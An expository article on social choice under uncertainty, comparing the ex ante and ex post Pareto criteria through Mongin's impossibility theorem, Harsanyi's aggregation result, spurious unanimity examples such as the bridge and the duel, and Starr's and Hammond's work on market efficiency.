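# Evaluating collective choices with the planner's own probabilities instead of the members' beliefs

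## When people agree on a choice but disagree about the facts

In welfare economics and social choice theory, the ex post criterion is a way of ranking uncertain options on behalf of a group. A planner assesses how well off each person would be under every way the facts could turn out, and weighs these possibilities using the planner's own probabilities. Under the rival ex ante criterion, each person judges the options by his or her own beliefs, and the social ranking follows those judgements. The two criteria are compatible when everyone holds the same beliefs. When beliefs differ, one criterion can favour an option that the other rejects, and welfare economists have argued since the 1970s over which to follow.

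The planner is whoever does the ranking, whether a government, an impartial observer or a machine. The members are the people on whose behalf the planner chooses.

### States, prospects and expected utility

A state is one complete way the uncertain facts could turn out. A prospect is an option together with what each member would get from it in each state. For example, the prospect of building a dam lists what each member would get if the next decade is wet and what each would get if it is dry.

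Economists keep two kinds of uncertainty apart. At the roulette table the probabilities come with the game and every player uses the same ones; economists call this risk. At the racecourse nobody supplies the probabilities, and people who back different horses usually have different ones in mind. The standard theory of choice for the racecourse is the one that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage showed that anyone whose preferences among prospects satisfy seven axioms ranks them as if by a formula. With two states it reads

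q(s₁) · V(x₁) + q(s₂) · V(x₂)

Here q(s₁) is the person's probability for state 1, x₁ is what the prospect yields in that state, and V(x₁) is the utility of x₁, its value to that person. The sum is the prospect's subjective expected utility, where "subjective" refers to q. A person's preferences reveal exactly one such probability, but two people can satisfy all seven axioms and hold different ones, and the axioms give neither a reason to change theirs. Preferences don't determine utility as fully, because its zero point and unit can be chosen freely, as they once could for temperature.

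Mongin and Pivato's handbook chapter *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* gives a case in which two members, A and B, must compare a prospect g with an alternative that leaves both at zero.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| B's probability | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| A's utility from g | 20 | −10 | 8 |
| B's utility from g | −10 | 20 | 8 |
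| Each member's utility from the alternative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 from g, and B expects −0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 8, so both prefer g. But A thinks state 1 is more likely, in which case g benefits A and hurts B, while B thinks state 2 is more likely, in which case g does the opposite. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) uses the term spurious unanimity for agreement in which opposed beliefs and opposed values offset each other.

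### Two Pareto principles

The Pareto principle requires a planner to respect the preferences that all members share. Under uncertainty it has two forms. One applies to people's preferences before the facts are known, and the other applies to their preferences in each possible state of the world, as if the facts were already known.

The ex ante Pareto principle holds that if every member prefers one prospect to another, judging by his or her own beliefs, the planner must prefer it too. The ex post Pareto principle holds that if every member is better off with one outcome than with another in a given state, the planner must rank it higher in that state. The ex ante principle requires the planner to prefer g to the alternative, but the ex post principle imposes no ranking, since in either state one member gains and the other loses.

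Under the ex ante principle, the planner takes each member's overall preference, which already combines beliefs with utilities, so it must respect the members' opinions about the facts as well as their interests. Under the ex post principle, the planner takes only the members' utilities, so B's belief about how likely state 2 is doesn't affect the evaluation.

Each principle also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version applies only where every member strictly prefers one option. The strong version also requires the planner to be indifferent between two options when every member is, and to prefer an option when at least one member prefers it and nobody prefers the other. The choice of version determines whether the theorem below leaves the planner with a bad answer or no answer.

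A criterion adds to the matching principle by specifying who has to be rational. Under the ex ante criterion, the members compute their own expected utilities, and the planner ranks an option higher when these are higher. Under the ex post criterion, the planner evaluates the members' welfare in each state and then takes the expectation using its own probabilities.

### The impossibility

If the utilities of A and B are comparable and the planner adds them, the planner also prefers g in the handbook's example. The utilities from g sum to 10 in either state, so this preference doesn't depend on what the planner believes about the states.

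If the loss rises from 10 to 25 and nothing else changes, A's expected utility from the new prospect, h, is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2. B's is also 2, because B's probabilities and payoffs are the reverse of A's. Both still prefer h to the alternative, but their utilities now sum to −5 in each state. A planner that adds utilities therefore knows, without any view about which state will occur, that h leaves the group worse off than the alternative does. The ex ante Pareto principle still requires the planner to choose h. A and B agree on h only because they disagree about the facts. A gains in expectation only if the probability of state 1 is above 5/9, and B only if it is below 4/9, so they could not both expect to gain if they shared the same probability.

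With different weights or a different probability, the planner could agree with the members in this one comparison. If it counted A's utility double and put a probability of 0.8 on state 1, it would score h at 6 and could accept their choice. But the ex ante principle covers every pair of prospects, and the planner must use the same weights and the same probability for all of them.

Suppose that the members of a group maximise subjective expected utility, and that the planner must do the same, using a probability and a utility function of its own, while also obeying the ex ante Pareto principle. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that in general the planner cannot meet both requirements in any acceptable way if the members differ in both their beliefs and their utilities.

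The words "acceptable way" are needed because of one degenerate case. Under the weak Pareto principle, the planner may copy one member's probabilities and utilities and disregard everyone else, since a planner who always agrees with one member never contradicts a unanimous strict preference. The strong principle rules this out. If the chosen member is indifferent between two options while another member prefers the first and no one prefers the second, the planner must prefer the first, but a planner who copies the chosen member would be indifferent.

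A case with two members and two states shows why. Under the ex ante principle, the planner's expected utility must equal a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant, for every prospect at once. The planner's side has two terms, one for each state, while the members' side has four, one for each member in each state. The two sides can match on all prospects if two of the four terms are zero, which means that one member has zero weight, or if the four terms combine into two, which requires the members to share either their probabilities or their utilities.

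With the handbook's probabilities and equal weights on A and B, the sum multiplies A's utility by 0.6 in state 1 and B's by 0.4, so A counts for one and a half times as much as B. In state 2 the factors are reversed, and B counts for one and a half times as much as A. An expected-utility planner in Savage's sense cannot favour A in state 1 and B in state 2, because the planner has a single utility function that gives an outcome the same value in every state. Changing the overall weights doesn't help, because it multiplies the ratio of A's factor to B's by the same number in both states, so the two ratios remain unequal.

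The theorem requires members' utilities to be different enough. For two members, Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* requires that neither utility function be a rescaled copy of the other, including a copy that reverses the other's preferences. Larger groups need stronger conditions, and without them some profiles of beliefs and utilities do admit a reasonable compromise. One common condition is that, for each member, there is some pair of outcomes that matters to that member and leaves all the others indifferent. This is plausible in a society where people have at least a few private concerns, so a planner has little hope of relying on the exceptions in practice.

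### Why Harsanyi's theorem escapes

Forty years earlier, the economist John Harsanyi reached a positive result from what look like the same premises. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he assumed that the members and the planner all maximise expected utility and that the planner respects unanimous preferences. It follows that the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. Harsanyi took this to support utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the total of people's welfare. Whether it does has long been disputed, but the mathematics is sound and does not require the planner to follow one member alone.

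The explanation is that Harsanyi's members choose among lotteries, gambles whose probabilities form part of their description. His world is the roulette table. As Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, point out, a common set of lotteries amounts to imposing identical probabilities on the members and the planner. With a common probability q, and with a and b as the weights on the two members, the four terms fold neatly into two:

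q(s₁) · [a · V_A(x₁) + b · V_B(x₁)] + q(s₂) · [a · V_A(x₂) + b · V_B(x₂)]

The expression in square brackets is the same function in both states and is the planner's utility function. Taking each member's expectation and then adding across members now gives the same result as adding across members within each state and then taking the expectation. If A and B both gave each state a probability of one half, each would expect 5 from g, for a total of 10, which is also the total in each state. Each would expect −2.5 from h, so the troublesome agreement would disappear.

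Aggregation also works when the members have the same utilities and differ only in their beliefs. The planner's probability is then a weighted average of the members' probabilities, a rule that statisticians call linear pooling. Problems arise only when members disagree about both utilities and probabilities, as they ordinarily do in any group large enough to need a planner. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in the obituary *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, therefore see the 1995 theorem as a challenge both to the relevance of Harsanyi's result and to the routine use of the ex ante Pareto principle in judging economic institutions such as financial markets.

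### The ways out

At least one of the assumptions has to be relaxed. One option is to require something weaker than expected utility, either of the planner alone or of the members too. Another is to weaken or abandon the ex ante Pareto principle. A third is to let the planner's scoring of outcomes vary with the state, so that A's welfare may count for more in state 1 and B's in state 2.

Requiring less rationality of the planner does little to avoid the impossibility. Critics of Savage most often attack the sure-thing principle, under which the ranking of two prospects must not depend on states where both yield the same outcome. Mongin and Pivato report in the handbook chapter that the impossibility still holds when statewise dominance replaces this principle. Statewise dominance is the much milder requirement that a prospect rank above another if it is better in every state. The prospect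 h suggests why the impossibility remains, since the planner rejected it only because it was worse in both states, without using any probabilities. In their 2019 paper, Mongin and Pivato require only that the planner rank outcomes coherently within each state and use the same ranking in every state. Together with the ex ante Pareto principle, this forces all the members to hold identical probabilities.

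The problem can remain even if people need not have an opinion on every comparison. Suppose that each person holds a range of probabilities and ranks one prospect above another only when every probability in the range supports it. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that the planner's range must then lie inside the range of every member to whom it gives any weight. If no probability is common to all the members' ranges, the planner must ignore at least one member's preferences. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets people regard some probabilities as more plausible than others, and even allows their preferences to be intransitive, so that someone may rank x above y and y above z without ranking x above z. The planner still has to ignore some member unless there is a probability that all of them find most plausible, and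 a slight disagreement about what is most plausible is enough to bring the problem back. Allowing vague beliefs therefore helps only when the members' beliefs overlap in this way.

State-dependent scoring removes the contradiction, but if it is unrestricted, the planner's preferences no longer determine the planner's probabilities. Mongin thinks this drawback is too serious for anyone who wants a planner with beliefs.

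The remaining option is to give up the ex ante Pareto principle. In his 1997 survey of the debate, which was published only in 2015, Mongin wrote that most writers seemed ready to do this to keep the planner rational. He added that they needed to argue for this choice, because even if individuals ought to maximise expected utility, it does not follow that a planner ought to. A planner that gives up the ex ante principle can still keep the ex post Pareto principle, which does not use anyone's probabilities. The following sections examine this approach, in which the planner maximises expected utility using the members' welfare in each state and its own probabilities, even where every member would choose differently based on his or her own.

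## How the ex post criterion evaluates a choice

A planner that applies the ex post criterion begins by listing the states and writing down how well off each member would be in every one of them. It then turns the members' welfare levels in each state into a single score, multiplies that score by its own probability for the state, and adds up the results. Let x_s be the list of the members' utilities in state s, w the function that scores such a list, and p(s) the planner's probability for s. The value of a prospect X is then

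W(X) = Σ p(s) · w(x_s)

where the sum runs over all the states. The planner ranks prospects by W. The function w is the ex post welfare function. It has to rise when the members become better off, as the ex post Pareto principle requires, and it has to be the same function in every state. Mongin and Pivato derive the formula from axioms about preferences, which a later section describes.

Suppose a town of two members can build a flood barrier that would lower each member's utility by 4. Without the barrier, a flood would lower the riverside member's utility by 100 and leave the hillside member's unchanged. If the planner adds utilities and puts the chance of a flood at 1 in 10, the total change is −8 with the barrier, whether or not there is a flood, and −10 in expectation without it, so the planner builds it. The riverside member may think the chance is only 1 in 100 and vote against the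 barrier, as the hillside member will in any case, but the planner's calculation uses neither opinion.

The planner makes an ex post evaluation before anyone knows which state will occur, although the name can suggest hindsight. The economist Peter Hammond, who defended the criterion in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), describes the planner as calculating welfare in each state separately, as though it already knew that state to be the true one, and only then combining the states. By this criterion, the decision to build the barrier can be right even though the planner estimates that it will probably never hold back a flood, because the planner had only its probabilities to base the decision on.

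The formula doesn't specify w. Under ex post utilitarianism, w is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, but Mongin and Pivato point out that the ex post criterion in general doesn't require a sum. An egalitarian planner may give extra weight to whoever is worse off. At the extreme, the planner may score each state by the utility of its worst-off member, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. The criterion also doesn't require p to bear any relation to the members' probabilities.

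The choice of w also determines how cautious the planner is. If every outcome were certain, the planner could use either w or its cube, because both rank outcomes in the same order. Under uncertainty, their expectations can rank prospects differently, so the planner can change only the zero point and unit of w without affecting the ranking. Hammond therefore treats w as containing a social attitude to risk. This differs from an attitude to inequality, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose one prospect gives both members 30 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and another gives both 10 in either state. At even odds, a planner that scores each state by its worst-off member values the first prospect at 15 and chooses it, while a planner that looks only at the worst state chooses the second.

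### What the planner needs to know about the members

The planner needs each member's utility from every outcome, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. A's gain of 20 can outweigh B's loss of 10 only if the two numbers measure the same thing, and Hammond concedes that there is little empirical evidence to guide such comparisons.

The ex post criterion does not need the members' probabilities. Their opinions may still matter because they affect behavior. People who don't believe a flood warning stay in their houses, for example, and the planner has to predict this to assign the right utilities to outcomes. Hammond treats information similarly, as a limit on which policies can work. Members can't act differently in two states they can't tell apart, and they may conceal what they know unless they benefit from revealing it. But none of this changes the planner's objective, which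 uses probabilities based on the planner's own information.

The planner chooses separately whether to adopt the members' attitudes to risk. In Mongin's *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (2019), Hammond says that the ex post approach could use these attitudes if they were ethically appropriate. One way is to measure utility on the scale that each member's choices among gambles reveal. If someone is indifferent between £400 for certain and an even chance of £1,000 or nothing, the utility of £400 on this scale lies halfway between the utilities of the other two amounts. A planner that adds up such utilities also adopts the members' caution. If it thinks the caution excessive, or irrelevant to how much good the money does, it can use another scale. Hammond adds that the planner could use the members' probabilities too, provided that it combines them directly, by some procedure of its own, rather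 than using expected utilities that already contain them.

### Three prospects that both members prefer

As before, A gives state 1 a probability of 0.6 and B gives it 0.4. The planner adds their utilities with equal weights and compares each of the following prospects with an alternative that gives both members zero utility.

| Prospect | A's utility in states 1 and 2 | B's utility in states 1 and 2 | A expects | B expects | Total in states 1 and 2 |
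|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 20, −10 | −10, 20 | 8 | 8 | 10, 10 |
| h | 20, −25 | −25, 20 | 2 | 2 | −5, −5 |
| k | 20, −20 | −19, 19 | 4 | 3.8 | 1, −1 |

The members want all three prospects. As before, the planner accepts g and refuses h whatever probability it gives state 1, but it need not share the members' reasons for wanting g. If it gives state 1 a probability of 0.8, it expects A to gain 14 from g and B to lose 4, and accepts g because the gain is larger. It expects both members to gain only if its probability for state 1 is between 1/3 and 2/3. Its agreement with the members on g also depends on adding their gains and losses. A planner that scores each state by its worst-off member values g at −10 and refuses it, whatever probability it gives state 1.

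The planner can refuse h by statewise dominance alone, without using probabilities, if A's weight is between 4/5 and 5/4 of B's. If A's weight is more than 5/4 of B's, A's gain in state 1 outweighs B's loss, so h is better than nothing in that state. If it is less than 4/5, h is better than nothing in state 2.

The expected total from k is p(s₁) − p(s₂), so the planner accepts k only if it gives state 1 a probability above 1/2. It accepts k if it shares A's probabilities, refuses if it shares B's, and is indifferent if it averages the two. A planner with B's beliefs refuses k even though B wants it, because A's expected loss is larger than B's expected gain. If state 1 has a probability of 0.4, for example, A can expect to lose 4 and B can expect to gain 3.8.

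A planner that gives up the ex ante principle can therefore have quite different grounds for refusing an option. When it refuses h, it can show the members that they will lose in total in either state, and they can check the arithmetic without changing their beliefs about the states. When it refuses k, it has to claim that its view of the odds is better than A's, and A may reasonably ask why. Cases like h are the more persuasive objection to the ex ante principle, but they do not justify refusing k, which requires a defence of the planner's probability.

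### Conflict without disagreement about the facts

Even members who agree on every probability can prefer a prospect that the planner rejects. In an example from Mongin and Pivato's handbook chapter, A and B both assign a probability of one half to each of two states and must choose between the prospects m and m′.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's utility from m | 9 | 81 | 45 |
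| B's utility from m | 81 | 9 | 45 |
| A's utility from m′ | 25 | 64 | 44.5 |
| B's utility from m′ | 64 | 25 | 44.5 |

Both members prefer m. A planner that adds their utilities also prefers m, because it yields a total of 90 in each state and m′ yields 89. But a planner that dislikes inequality might add the square roots of the utilities instead, so that an extra unit counts for less the more a person already has. This planner scores m at 3 + 9 = 12 in each state and m′ at 5 + 8 = 13, so it chooses m′.

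The members have made no mistake about the facts, and the planner does not need its probability to overrule them, since m′ scores higher in both states. The planner can object on behalf of the person who loses the gamble. Whichever member loses under m will end up with 9, but would have had 25 under m′. The members can answer that each of them knew this and preferred to take the chance. This answer is stronger for m than for h because m gives them more in total, and anyone who thinks that fair odds make an unequal result acceptable will side with them.

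The disagreement matters for public spending. Pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters expose everybody to a small risk but severely harm only a few people. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), cited by Mongin and Pivato, observe that a planner who objects to inequality in outcomes will typically spend more on preventing such events than one who objects only to inequality in people's expectations.

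Adding square roots also makes the planner more cautious than the members when there is no inequality. Suppose the choice is between a gamble that gives each member 100 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and a certain 36 each. At even odds, both members prefer the gamble, which gives each an expected 50. The planner scores the gamble at 10 and the certain option at 12, and so refuses the gamble. In *Assessing risky social situations*, the economist Marc Fleurbaey asks whether a concern about unequal outcomes can justify this kind of paternalism where the outcomes are equal, and it is hard to see how it could. He mentions a variant, due to the philosopher John Broome and to Hammond, that keeps the utilitarian sum but changes the measure of utility. Hammond acknowledged in 1982, however, that once utility covers every ethical concern, it may bear little relation to what people prefer.

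Insurance leads to a similar conflict. In Hammond's example, Mr A dislikes risk, Mrs B cares only about her average income, and they agree about the probabilities. Both gain in expectation if B takes over the risk to A's income in return for a small premium. B then has less than A when their combined income is low and more when it is high. A planner that wanted equal incomes in every state would have to undo an ordinary insurance contract.

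According to Hammond, the ex ante and ex post approaches coincide only if the planner and the members share their probabilities and the function w is a weighted sum of the utilities that the members' own choices under risk reveal, with weights that don't vary with the state. In a footnote he mentions that one could do without the shared probabilities by weighting each member's utility in each state in proportion to that member's probability for the state. If the planner gives the two states equal probabilities, A's weight becomes 1.2 in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2, and B's weights are the reverse. The score of h then rises from −5 to 4 in both states, and the planner accepts it. Hammond considers such a scheme "completely indefensible". He doesn't give his reason, but one objection is that if state 1 occurs, A's welfare counts for one and a half times as much as B's merely because A thought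 that state more likely than B did.

### When markets reach an ex post optimum

Economists first distinguished between the two approaches while studying markets. In the 1950s, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu extended the theory of competitive markets to uncertainty by treating an umbrella when it rains and an umbrella when it is dry as two different goods. People trade contracts that deliver a good only in a given state, such as rain. Under the usual assumptions, a competitive market in these contracts leaves no way to raise one trader's expected utility without lowering another's.

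Jacques Drèze distinguished efficiency by the traders' own expectations from efficiency in the results in a paper he presented in Rome in 1965. Two years later, Peter Diamond wrote in a footnote to a paper on the stock market that he would follow the ex ante approach, though the ex post approach could be an interesting alternative. Hammond recalls in an interview that he heard of the idea from his Oxford supervisor, James Mirrlees, who credited it to Diamond.

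Starr (1973), in *Optimal Production and Allocation Under Uncertainty*, worked out when an allocation that is efficient in expectation is also efficient in its results. He thought efficiency in expectation was "a normative dead end", because people care about what they actually get. In his two-period model, everyone knows the state in the first period, and one of several states will occur in the second. An allocation is an ex post Pareto optimum for the state that occurs if no other distribution of first-period goods and that state's goods would actually have made one trader better off and none worse off. Starr's test involves hindsight because it looks only at the state that occurred, unlike the planner's calculation of W.

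A small example shows how a market can fail the test. Suppose A and B each own one unit of a single good today and will own one unit tomorrow in either state. Their utility in each period is the logarithm of what they consume, and their probabilities for state 1 are still 0.6 and 0.4. In market equilibrium, both consume 1 unit today. A holds contracts for 1.2 units in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2, and B holds the reverse.

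State 1 now occurs. With logarithmic utility, a person is better off when the product of the amounts consumed in the two periods is larger. A has 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 and B has 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If A had consumed 0.1 more today and 0.1 less tomorrow, and B the reverse, A would have had 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 and B would have had 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so both would have been better off. If state 2 had occurred, they would have wanted the opposite swap. They could not have agreed in advance on an exchange that made both better off in both states. Such an exchange would also have raised both their expected utilities, and market trading had already ruled out any such gain.

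Starr proved that this happens generally. The market's allocation can be efficient in the state that occurs only if all the traders could have held the same probability for that state without wanting to change their consumption. When utility functions are smooth and everyone consumes something in each period, as in the example, the traders must actually have held the same probability. If the condition fails for every state, the result will be inefficient whichever state occurs. The market always distributes the goods within a single period and state efficiently, so the inefficiency lies in how traders divide their consumption between today and tomorrow or between states.

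In an economy where people only exchange goods, the condition is also sufficient. Efficiency then comes "not from the accuracy of traders' beliefs but from their unanimity", as Starr puts it. If A and B had both assigned the same badly wrong probability to state 1, their trades would still have passed his test. Production is different, because a farmer who plants drought-resistant seed in a wet year will have a poor harvest even if every other farmer also expected a drought. Starr's theorems about exchange therefore give a reason to regret disagreement among traders, but not to think that a planner's probability is better than theirs.

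Starr considered traders without a planner. Hammond introduced one, with its own welfare function and probabilities, in a 1981 paper that he summarises in *Abstracts of Articles and Research Papers*. He found that markets in state-contingent contracts cannot achieve the planner's full optimum if the members' probabilities differ from the planner's, or if the planner's attitude to the risks that individuals bear differs from their own. Prospect k shows the effect of different probabilities, and prospect m shows the effect of different attitudes to risk.

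Markets keep much of their usual role under Hammond's remedy. In each period the planner makes lump-sum transfers, whose size depends on the state but not on people's own behaviour. Ordinary markets for immediate delivery are then enough, provided that the members' utility functions satisfy a technical condition on how they depend on time. The planner thus decides how purchasing power varies from state to state, which the members would otherwise have settled among themselves through contracts and bets. Mongin and Pivato (2019) observe that Starr and Hammond considered only two solutions, endorsing one criterion and rejecting the other, which in Hammond's case was the ex ante criterion.

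### The argument from dynamic consistency

A planner who gives up the ex ante principle to keep maximising expected utility needs a reason to maximise it. Harsanyi argued that a planner should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. The economist Amartya Sen replied that this begs the question of what those standards are. In his 1982 chapter, Hammond sought a better justification by considering decisions that unfold over time. He argued that a planner who doesn't maximise expected utility is likely to revise their plans as events occur. They would have to anticipate their own later choices, much as someone prone to addiction would be wise to foresee this and avoid the drug.

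Under the ex ante criterion, a planner adds the members' expected utilities before the state is known, gets 2 + 2 = 4, and accepts the prospect h. Once the state is known, the members' utilities add up to −5 whether it is state 1 or state 2, and the planner would cancel h if it could. It could have known this before accepting h. A planner that applies the ex post criterion with equal weights refuses h at the outset.

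The ex ante planner can avoid the reversal if, after state 1 occurs, it keeps counting A's welfare one and a half times as much as B's, in line with the probabilities A and B held beforehand. Its plan is then consistent, but only because it uses the weights that Hammond called indefensible. So the inconsistency alone doesn't refute the ex ante criterion. The argument also needs the premise that a person's past beliefs should not affect how much their welfare counts.

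A dispute about fairness also concerns consistency over time. In another paper of 1967, Diamond compared giving a benefit to A outright with tossing a coin to decide whether A or B receives it. Either way, one member gets the benefit and the other does not, so a planner that applies the ex post criterion and treats the members alike is indifferent. Diamond thought that the planner should toss the coin, because this gives B a fair chance. But if the coin falls in A's favour, the planner faces the same choice again, and its reason for the first toss seems to be a reason for another.

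Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered in 1992, as Fleurbaey reports, that a planner can avoid this by letting its decisions depend on the past. B has already had a fair chance, so there is no need for a second toss. Hammond resists this kind of answer. His later work represents a decision problem as a tree of choices and chance events, and requires a decision maker at any point in the tree to choose as if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. In the interview with Mongin, he objects that people would otherwise have to worry about everything that came before a choice, including their own past resolutions. He is discussing individual decisions there, and the objection may be fair for those. It is weaker against a planner that cares about fairness, because such a planner would want to remember whether B has already had a chance.

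Even if Hammond is right about all this, consistency over time requires the planner to have some probability and to revise it as evidence comes in, but it does not determine whose probability the planner should use. A planner that gives state 1 a probability of 0.6 will accept k, one that gives it 0.4 will refuse, and neither will have to depart from its plans. Hammond says the planner's probabilities may be no more than its "best guess" based on all the information it has, but A and B could say the same of theirs. Consistency does not determine w either. A planner that adds utilities and one that adds their square roots can both carry out their plans to the end, although the first chooses m and the second m′.

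## Why unanimous preference may not bind the planner

The impossibility theorem forces a choice between the ex ante Pareto principle and a planner that maximises expected utility, but it doesn't show that the principle is the one to reject. Anyone who rejects it should be able to say what is wrong with it. One objection is that members can agree for reasons that contradict each other. Another is that people have no special authority over questions of fact. Some economists and philosophers also argue that a planner should follow what people would want if they knew more, which applies even when everyone agrees about the probabilities.

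### Preference, consent and welfare

In his 1997 paper on spurious unanimity, Mongin separates the Pareto principle from two others that people often confuse with it. One is democratic sovereignty, the principle that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people, so that whatever the citizens decide unanimously should be done. But people can decide on something they don't prefer. All the voters may vote for candidate X, some tactically, even though several prefer W or Z. Democratic sovereignty makes X the legitimate president, but the Pareto principle doesn't apply because the voters' preferences never agreed.

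The other principle, compatible welfare, is that the planner should choose one option over another if it gives every member more welfare. Welfare, too, is different from preference. A smoker may prefer to keep smoking though quitting would be better for him overall, even counting his unsatisfied cravings.

Without these two principles, only the bare fact of preference remains, and Mongin thinks it carries little weight. If someone prefers reading to gymnastics, it doesn't follow that she should neglect exercise or that the town should spend more on libraries. The preference doesn't gain force just because everyone happens to share it.

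He then makes three claims about the planner's reasons:

- The planner should have reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option higher.
- The members' preferences are not in themselves such a reason.
- The planner may derive its reasons only from the members' preferences and from the members' own reasons for them.

The last claim expresses a kind of individualism, since the planner contributes no values or opinions of its own. If the members have the same reasons for their preference, the planner can adopt them. If their reasons conflict, it cannot adopt them all, and it has no permitted way of choosing between them. Their agreement then gives it no reason to prefer or oppose the option, so Mongin's planner reaches no verdict.

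In Mongin's argument, every member satisfies Savage's axioms and can defend what they want. He thought it would be too easy to attack unanimity by pointing out that people sometimes have bad reasons or none. The problem comes from how the reasons differ from one member to another.

### A bridge and a duel

Mongin gives the example of a proposed bridge over the river between two countries, L and T. L is poor, with old crafts, farming that does little harm to the environment, and a peaceful social life. T has grown rich quickly, damaging its traditions and environment. Some people in L expect the bridge to bring in many goods, people and techniques from T, and hope these will end a way of life they consider backward. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge only to make it a little more convenient, because they think L is too small to interest T's businessmen. Everybody in L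 wants the bridge, and an international organisation will pay for it as soon as they agree.

Mongin's story has no numbers, but they are easy to add. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and having no bridge is worth zero to both. The modernisers slightly dislike having only a little trade, because it would make the old life more comfortable and so prolong it.

| | Influx | Trickle | Expected utility |
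|---|---|---|---|
| Modernisers' probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Traditionalists' probability | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Modernisers' utility from the bridge | 10 | −5 | 7 |
| Traditionalists' utility from the bridge | −25 | 10 | 3 |
| Total utility from the bridge | −15 | 5 | |

The modernisers expect a gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, and the traditionalists expect a gain of −0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 10 = 3. Yet no single probability of an influx would make both groups want the bridge, because the modernisers gain in expectation only if it is above 1/3, and the traditionalists only if it is below 2/7.

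A planner that adds utilities and shares the traditionalists' beliefs will build the bridge because it expects a total gain of 1, even though it expects the modernisers to lose 2. If it shares the modernisers' beliefs, it will refuse because it expects the traditionalists to lose 18. Mongin argues that a planner that agrees with the unanimous preference must have endorsed one of the two systems of reasons, so its decision does not rest on the unanimity.

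Applying the ex post criterion also conflicts with Mongin's third claim, because the planner then uses its own probability. His argument supports the view that the planner need not follow the members' agreement, but it doesn't support using the planner's probability instead.

In the other well-known example, the planner needs no probability. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. At 85 per cent, the expected utility of fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, so both prefer to fight.

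Each gentleman would fight only if he thought his chance of winning was above 5/6, and they cannot both be right. Their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. The duel therefore resembles the earlier prospect h, which a planner with equal weights can refuse without any view of the odds, while the bridge resembles k. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society cannot use the gentlemen's unanimity to justify the duel, not that the duel should not take place. They then restrict the Pareto principle to prospects whose probabilities everyone agrees on.

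Both stories involve large disagreements about the facts, but small ones are enough. Suppose A puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.3 and B puts it at 0.2, so both think rain unlikely. The probability that it rains or a fair die shows 1 or 2 is then 1 − 0.7 × 2/3, or about 0.53, for A and 1 − 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.47, for B. If A prefers tea and B prefers coffee, both will want to be served tea if this event happens and coffee if it doesn't, rather than the reverse.

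Mongin shows that, under Savage's axioms, if two people's probabilities differ at all and they rank one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, infinitely many choices produce spurious unanimity. So a planner can't treat these cases as rare exceptions to an otherwise sound principle.

### Do conflicting reasons deprive an agreement of its force?

People are often right to act on an agreement they reached for different reasons. Two flatmates may decide to sell their car, one to save money and the other to cut emissions. Under Mongin's definition, their agreement is spurious because their reasons differ, but a planner could accept both reasons at once. His argument therefore applies only when the reasons conflict, while his definition also covers agreements where they don't.

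Opposed reasons for a unanimous preference are not always enough for the planner to set it aside. A and B wanted the earlier prospect g because each thought a different state more likely, but they would still have agreed on it if both had thought the states equally likely. Their opposed beliefs explain why each expected as much as 8, but not why both expected to gain. The agreement on the bridge, however, would disappear under any shared probability.

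Mongin extends his argument to choices without uncertainty. In a second version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy L's traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" welcome the first effect and regret the second, because they fear that the poor will demand more political influence once they are better off. The "sentimentalists" feel the reverse. If each group cares more about the effect it likes, say gaining 10 from it and losing 4 from the other, both gain 6 on balance and want the bridge. Mongin holds that the planner should not endorse even this agreement, because the planner would first have to decide whether the two effects are good or bad.

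That is hard to accept, because ordinary exchange often depends on opposed values. Someone sells a flat because the street is noisy, and the buyer wants it because the street is lively. Both know how loud the street is and get what they expected, and a planner can approve of the sale without deciding whether the noise is a good thing. Mongin could fairly answer that the planner is then relying on the parties' compatible welfare and not on their preferences. But by that reasoning the planner may also build the bridge for the cynics and sentimentalists, since both groups are better off with it.

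The extension also matters to anyone who rejects the ex ante Pareto principle but keeps the ex post one. Mongin points out that if opposed reasons undermine agreement about outcomes that involve no uncertainty, they also undermine the ex post principle when it concerns preferences. The principle avoids this objection only if it concerns how well off people are.

A defender of the bridge might also argue that the people of L asked for it and that it is their country. This is an appeal to democratic sovereignty, which Mongin allows. He thinks spurious unanimity is probably a problem for that principle too, but not one serious enough to call the principle into question. A referendum can therefore give the people of L a claim to the bridge without giving the planner a reason to think L would be better off with it. Whether overruling them would be disrespectful is a question about paternalism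 and doesn't depend on whether their shared preference is evidence of anything.

Mongin also considered a compromise under which unanimity binds the planner only if the members agree on both the relevant probabilities and utilities. This compromise avoids the impossibility theorem, but he eventually rejected it because two members may agree on a probability merely because each lacks information the other has.

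These tests support a narrower conclusion than Mongin's original one. Members' agreement carries little weight when it depends on factual beliefs that no single observer could hold at once. Opposed values, as in the sale of the flat, do not make agreement count for less.

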